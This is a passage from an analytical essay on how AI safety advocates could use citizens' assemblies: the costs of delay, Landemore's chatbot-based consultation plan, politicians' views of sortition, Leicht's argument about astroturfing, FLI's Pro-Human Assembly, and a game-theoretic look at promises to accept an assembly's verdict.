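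### Time as a cost

The Belgian AI panel took about six months from the start of the project to its report. Climate Assembly UK took 15 months from its announcement to its report. The Global Assembly's sessions lasted only 11 weeks, but its final report came out a year later.

If ministers announced an AI assembly in December 2026, it would report in March 2028 on the British timetable. One announced in September 2025 would be reporting about now. Its members would have finished their hearings in about August 2026, a month before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development should slow down. In the preamble to their report, as published by the EPFL AI Center, the Swiss assembly's members describe AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and call on authorities to act without delay.

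To include delay in the invented comparison, suppose a policy loses 3% of its remaining value each month as companies build what it was meant to control. France took 28 months to get from an announcement to a law. After that long, the policy would keep about 43% of its value, and the unsubsidised assembly would cost $52 million instead of $22 million for the same benefit.

But lobbying can also be slow. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask took three and a half years to get a climate law, and at that speed the lobbying figure would rise from $20 million to $72 million. Sobel's kill switch amendment reached a debate within three months because a suitable bill was already before Parliament. If it had passed then, the delay would have raised the cost only to about $22 million.

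The objection that assemblies are too slow is strongest when a bill is already moving and advocates want to amend it. It is weaker when no bill is ready, as with frontier AI in Britain, because officials would spend much of the next year deciding what to do anyway. An assembly could use that time to work on a question that changes slowly, such as who must prove that a system is safe.

### Landemore's three-stage plan

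Landemore's August 2026 essay is partly a reply to this problem. Her plan starts with the quickest method and adds slower ones as time allows.

In the first stage, the companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into a draft that shows where regions disagree. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. In the third, countries would hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would then approve, change or replace the earlier text. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

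The companies can reach many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, and Meta had already held small-group discussions online with almost 6,500 people from 32 countries. The first stage would cost safety advocates almost nothing, since the companies would pay for it.

Even a large survey of users can misrepresent the public. Suppose a quarter of adults use chatbots, and 60% of users want faster AI development but only 30% of everyone else does. Overall support is 37.5%, but a consultation with users would put it at 60%, whether it reached ten thousand of them or a hundred million. In defence of a document based on such a consultation, Landemore points out that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations corrected this.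 But those corrections took many decades, and she starts with chatbots because there may be very little time.

The models that summarise the answers could distort them too. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent, and in some cases more secular or individualistic than those of any society.

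Company control is probably the more serious weakness for safety advocates. The companies would run the survey and their models would write the summary, even though a slowdown would restrict those same companies. Landemore suggests having several models debate to create a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few laboratories would still control them all. To reduce the problem, an independent body could write the questions and publish the answers without users' names, so that other researchers could check the summary, but the companies would have to agree.

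The first stage amounts to an open consultation, because it has neither a lottery nor discussion between participants. The second adds discussion, but it would become representative only if organisers recruited people who don't use the companies' products. Recruiting them would require something like the Global Assembly's network of local hosts and interpreters, which would take up much of the time and money the online format was supposed to save. The third stage would still need governments and the UN to commission it.

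## How officials judge activists who call for assemblies

Safety advocates who want a government to commission an assembly have to convince an official that it is worth holding and that the advocates aren't trying to rig the result. No published study appears to have asked officials what they think of AI safety groups that make this request, so their views have to be inferred from less direct evidence. Political scientists have asked politicians, mostly in Belgium, about assemblies in general, and people who follow AI policy have opinions about how officials treat organised campaigns.

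### What politicians say about assemblies

Politicians tend to like assemblies as a source of advice but don't want them to make decisions. In *When Citizen Deliberation Enters Real Politics*, Niessen (2019) studied an assembly in the Belgian province of Luxemburg. In autumn 2015, 33 residents met over three weekends to propose how the province could cover its energy needs from renewable sources by 2050. Niessen sent questionnaires to 78 politicians, from mayors to members of the federal parliament, and to 50 companies and 30 associations with an interest in the subject. After the assembly had published its recommendations, 81 of the 158 replied. Most had a fairly good impression of it, but few wanted its recommendations to be binding. Opinions had been almost the same before the assembly began.

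Niessen then interviewed 12 of the politicians and 16 people from the companies and associations, and found four views of the role an assembly should have. Roughly, people with an elitist view want elected politicians to decide, and those with an expert view want specialists to guide the politicians. A third group values assemblies as a way to reconnect politicians with voters, and a fourth wants to reinvent decision-making by giving citizens a larger part in it. People's views were related to how far they agreed with this assembly's recommendations. Niessen takes this as a sign that their interests influenced their opinion of the method, but people who already admire assemblies may also judge their proposals more generously. In either case, a safety group shouldn't expect a well-run assembly to impress a minister who dislikes its recommendations.

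Jacquet, Niessen and Reuchamps (2020), in *Sortition, its advocates and its critics*, surveyed 124 members of Belgium's federal and regional parliaments and 1,000 citizens in 2017. They asked about four uses of sortition: a parliamentary chamber of citizens, a chamber that mixes citizens with elected members, local councils, and assemblies that only advise. The parliamentarians largely opposed anything beyond advice, although those on the left tended to favour a mixed chamber. Only 26% of the parliamentarians replied, and if those interested in sortition were more likely to answer, parliamentarians as a whole may be even less keen.

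Jacquet, Niessen and Reuchamps (2019) reported in *Should Sortition Be Introduced in Parliament?* that most Belgian citizens, like most parliamentarians, rejected a chamber chosen by lottery, though a larger minority of citizens supported one. In Germany, according to *Citizen Deliberation in Germany*, a large majority of the public wanted deliberative panels in federal politics. These findings are compatible because a deliberative panel takes much less power from elected members than a new chamber would. In Belgium, sortition appealed most to citizens who were dissatisfied with politics and had a lower social status. A politician may therefore hear a call for an assembly as a complaint about politicians.

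Politicians also doubt how much ordinary people know. For *More Competent Thus More Legitimate?* (2023), Sacha Rangoni, Camille Bedock and David Talukder interviewed Belgian parliamentarians, many of whom questioned whether citizens were competent to do the work of elected representatives. This doubt might be strongest for a subject like frontier AI, though few legislators are experts on it either. Assembly members who had spent three weekends questioning specialists could easily know more about it than an MP who had attended one briefing.

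Politicians in Washington would probably be less comfortable with assemblies than these studies suggest. Every federal and regional parliament in Belgium has used citizen panels, and the Luxemburg assembly was proposed by a politician and approved unanimously by the provincial legislature, so nobody was reacting to activists. Still, the studies suggest that a safety group should ask for advice and a guaranteed reply rather than a binding decision. In Luxemburg, the responsible member of the provincial executive gave the council a written response about seven months after the assembly reported. Extinction Rebellion demanded that the British government be led by an assembly's decisions, a kind of power that most parliamentarians oppose handing over.

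An activist group might instead ask for seats on a panel, as the Harvard wage campaigners did. *Turning Up the Heat* (2007), by Carolyn Hendriks, John Dryzek and Christian Hunold, compares forums of partisans, who already represent a side, with forums of citizens who do not. The citizens deliberated better, but their forums could struggle to win acceptance from outsiders and to affect policy. Partisans had considerable trouble deliberating at all. An official who wants to know what undecided people would conclude therefore has good reason to keep PauseAI and Google off the panel and hear from both as witnesses. This makes the result more credible, but no powerful group feels bound by it.

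### Leicht's astroturfing argument

Leicht's objection to building a popular movement for AI safety depends on how officials interpret public support. Suppose 5,000 people contact a legislator to demand limits on AI. In Leicht's account, the legislator is less interested in winning their votes than in what their demand indicates about wider public opinion. If the legislator learns that a safety funder paid to recruit and organise them, their demand becomes much weaker evidence of that opinion.

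Some invented numbers show how large the discount could be. If one in 100 people who feel strongly about an issue normally contacts a legislator, a legislator who receives 5,000 messages can infer that about 500,000 voters are concerned. If a funded campaign has found one in four of those people and prompted them to write, the legislator can infer only 20,000 from the same number of messages.

Leicht's main example is the July 2025 vote in which 99 US senators rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. He attributes this partly to genuine public opposition, whose best-known spokespeople were the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. The moratorium's supporters had no good answer to that opposition. Leicht argues that if safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, the supporters could have blamed those groups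 for the phone calls opposing the moratorium. PauseAI did contribute to the opposition, but he thinks its part was too small compared with Bannon's for the moratorium's supporters to use against it.

He also writes that senior officials in the Trump administration watch how AI safety money flows into advocacy and readily dismiss advice they can link to the main funders. He names no official and cites no study, so this is his impression, though he follows the debate closely. The claim is plausible because the money is easy to trace. Coefficient Giving accounted for roughly 70% of the safety funding that Manifund listed for 2025. Leicht notes that AI safety's reputation also suffered from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and AI safety donor who went to prison for fraud.

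Supporters of a movement reply that organised support is still support. A voter persuaded by a funded campaign has the same vote as anyone else, and trade unions and political parties also pay people to organise. Opponents called the Tea Party astroturf because well-funded conservative groups had helped to organise it. But its rallies affected the next election, so a legislator who ignored it on those grounds would have made a mistake.

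Leicht answers that this reply assumes officials are counting supporters, when they are really estimating public opinion. He is probably right about legislators who have no other evidence of it. But by September 2026 five national polls had found majorities worried about the speed of AI, and an official who has seen them doesn't need to estimate public concern from the number of letters. Leicht wrote a year earlier, when there was less evidence of this kind. His argument is now stronger against claims that voters want a particular policy, such as a pause, than against claims that they are worried.

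It also applies differently to an assembly than to a petition or a march. Paying for the lottery does not let a funder choose the members, so the members' opinions remain some evidence of what other residents would think. An official who distrusts the funder would look at who wrote the question and selected the witnesses. If the funder did either, the official could discount the recommendations as heavily as 5,000 prompted letters.

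### An appeal to join AI assemblies

In February 2025 the French organisation Missions Publiques announced an international coalition, with partners at Yale and Stanford, to hold citizens' assemblies on AI. A safety advocate soon posted an appeal on an online forum. The advocate worried that most of these assemblies would barely mention severe risks, and that politicians would then treat the question as settled. The advocate compared them to a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution mattered and climate change could wait.

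The appeal urged scientists to become well known enough for assembly members to request them as witnesses, and urged funders to pay for popular videos that future members might see. It also suggested that informed people coordinate and consider becoming members where participation was voluntary. The advocate warned against hijacking the discussion, concealing conflicts of interest or flooding an assembly with applications, and said that funders should be fully open about their involvement.

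Most officials would see nothing wrong with trying to get experts heard, since every interest group does it. They would be more likely to object to coordinating volunteers for the members' seats, because an assembly's value depends on nobody having arranged who its members are. An official who found the appeal after an assembly had recommended strict limits on AI might wonder which members had read it, even if none had. The warnings would help the advocate's case, but opponents would be unlikely to quote them.

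A proper lottery protects well against this tactic. The organisers of the Swiss assembly on AI wrote to 7,000 people. If one adult in 10,000 were a committed safety advocate (an invented figure), the letters would have reached fewer than one advocate on average. Advocates could take a large share of the seats only if organisers let people apply without an invitation. A safety group that wants officials to trust an assembly should therefore tell its supporters not to apply to one with open registration.

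### A petition with 85 signatures

The British petition for an urgent citizens' assembly on AI closed on 24 September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament. A petition needs 10,000 signatures to get a government response and 100,000 to be considered for debate in Parliament.

An official would have no reason to suspect astroturfing behind a petition with 85 signatures, since a funded campaign would surely have found more, but would have no reason to act on it either. The low total shows that no organisation with a large mailing list had made an assembly a priority. It isn't evidence that British people oppose the idea, because hardly any of them can have heard of the petition.

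The petition's wording would not have helped. It said that the government "must enact all recommendations", before anyone knew what they would be. Most of the Belgian parliamentarians would have rejected that condition, and a British minister could not promise it, since Parliament would have to pass any new laws. The petition also cited Hinton's warning about extinction, so an official could guess which recommendations its author hoped for. That is a legitimate reason to want an assembly, but an official might ask whether the author would also want the government to enact a recommendation to speed up AI.

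### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026, and calls it a "1-day convening of leaders & advocates". It was not a citizens' assembly, and there is no sign that anyone chose its participants by lottery. *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people came. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes the event's purpose as convincing Congress to work faster to limit the effects of AI.

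The announced speakers came from across American politics. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed Sanders, Bannon, Blackburn and Casar, along with the head of a teachers' union, a Catholic archbishop, two film actors and a mother whose son had died by suicide after using a chatbot. The institute had already made its position public in March, when it issued 33 principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of about 40 organisations, including ControlAI, PauseAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Nine days after the event, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt work on AI that improves itself.

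The event displayed a coalition effectively. Leicht's discount applies less to a teachers' union than to a group that safety funders created, because the union has its own members and would exist without the AI debate. Elected politicians appeared even though the institute organised the event, but most of them already agreed with the institute. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day, but there is no evidence that the event persuaded her. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose support any bill would need, had told CNN the weekend before that hurried regulation would lose the race with China.

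The D.C. summit on AI couldn't show what informed citizens would recommend. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on which ones. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology. Speakers at a rally can leave that disagreement unresolved, but members of a citizens' assembly would have had to choose between the two approaches, find a compromise or record that they could not agree.

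The institute called its event an "assembly", which is an ordinary word for a gathering, and did not claim to have chosen participants by lot. But the name could cause trouble if the institute asked Congress for a citizens' assembly next year. A sceptical official might expect another event with invited speakers and a conclusion written beforehand, and the institute would have to explain how a citizens' assembly differs before it could argue for one.

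### What a promise to accept the result is worth

A safety group could try to show good faith by promising, before an assembly meets, to accept whatever it recommends. Whether this should impress an official depends on what the group gives up by making the promise. Economists call an action a costly signal if only people with some hidden quality would find it worth taking. A ten-year guarantee on a car is an example, because only a manufacturer of reliable cars can afford the repairs.

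A group that promises to accept an assembly's recommendation loses (1 − *q*) × *L* on average, where *q* is the chance that the assembly agrees with the group and *L* is the group's loss from accepting a recommendation it opposes. If *L* is 10, the average loss is 1 when *q* is 0.9 and 5 when *q* is 0.5. So an official learns little from the promise when polls already favour the group.

An official might well assume that activists who call for an assembly expect it to agree with them. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI. According to the institute's *statement of shared principles on ai* (2026), the most popular principle was that humanity must remain in control of AI, which 83% supported. But few people would argue for the opposite, and the figure is very weak evidence of how an assembly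 would vote on stopping a training run.

The assembly's voting rule can matter more than the exact poll result. Suppose 60% of the public supports a pause, the lottery picks 100 people purely at random and nobody changes their mind. There is about a 97% chance that most members support a pause, so a group that promises to accept a majority vote has an expected loss of only 0.3. Under Snohomish County's 80% threshold, the expected loss would be nearly 10, because there is almost no chance that 80 members support a pause. Deliberation makes both outcomes less certain, but an official would still need to know the threshold before deciding how much credit the group deserves.

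The official also has to consider which other groups would make the same promise. In an example with invented numbers, one group sincerely wants the public to decide, so it loses only 4 if the assembly goes against it. A second group wants a pause no matter what and loses 10. Either group gains 3 if officials trust it.

| Chance that the assembly agrees | Cost to the group that wants the public to decide | Cost to the group that wants a pause at any price | Who makes the promise |
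|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 1 | Both |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | Only the first |
| 20% | 3.2 | 8 | Neither |

Officials can use the promise to tell the two groups apart only if the chance of agreement is between 25% and 70%. Above 70%, the insincere group would make the promise too, and below 25%, even the sincere group wouldn't. If a group makes no promise, an official therefore can't conclude that it is insincere, since it may expect to lose.

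A group can also break its promise. If the second group would lose only 2 from the embarrassment, it will break the promise rather than lose 10 by keeping it. With a 50% chance that the assembly agrees with it, its average loss then falls from 5 to 1, and it can again imitate the first group. Campaigners could make a breach more embarrassing by promising something precise, for instance that if the assembly rejects a pause, they will not lobby that parliament for one before the next election.

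Many safety advocates would find such a promise impossible to keep, and officials know it. Someone who thinks that AI may kill everyone has an enormous *L*, so keeping the promise would be a great sacrifice, and it is hard to believe that this person would stay silent because 51 residents disagreed. A smaller commitment might be more convincing. The group could promise to publicise the result even if it loses, not to attack a process it had approved, and to state openly that it still disagrees.

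### Other ways to show good faith

Activists would probably convince an official more by handing control to an independent commissioning body than by making any promise, because the official can check that they have done it. An AI safety funder could offer a parliamentary committee money on the terms that Climate Assembly UK's foundations accepted, with no say in the design, and put the offer in writing before the committee has agreed on a question. The funder would then risk paying for an assembly on another topic, such as AI in schools, and someone who only wanted a verdict in favour of a pause would be reluctant to take that risk.

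Giving opponents places on the board that selects the evidence works partly by making the result harder to predict. If AI companies and researchers who doubt the risk of extinction can choose some of the witnesses, the chance of a favourable verdict might fall from 90% to 60%. In the example above, the group that wants a pause no matter what would see its expected loss from promising to accept the result rise from 1 to 4. That is more than the 3 it gains from being trusted, so it would not promise. The sincere group's expected loss would be 1.6, so it still would. Opponents on the board would also find it harder to call the evidence one-sided afterwards.

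Disclosing funding is necessary but shows much less about a group's intentions, since a sincere group and a manipulative one could have the same donor. Disclosure may hurt the group at first, if officials dismiss advice from the main safety funders as readily as Leicht believes. Hiding the donor is still worse, because if a journalist uncovered the name after the assembly had reported, opponents would have a reason to reject all its recommendations.

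Timing is easier for campaigners to control. Their support for an assembly means more if they declare it before organisers publish the question, the threshold and the list of witnesses, because those details make *q* easier to estimate. A group with private polls could still know more than the official does. If its polls put the chance of a favourable verdict at 90% while the official thought it was 50%, the official would credit the group with taking a bigger risk than it was. Publishing the polls along with the promise would remove that advantage.

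Widely reported polls on whether AI is moving too fast make it easier to predict how an assembly would vote on slowing AI down in general than on who should have to prove that a system is safe, or how long an emergency shutdown order should last. A safety group would therefore take a more visible risk by backing an assembly on one of the two more specific questions. Taking that risk would most impress undecided officials. Officials who oppose any limits on AI would probably judge the assembly by its answer, as many people in Luxemburg seem to have done.
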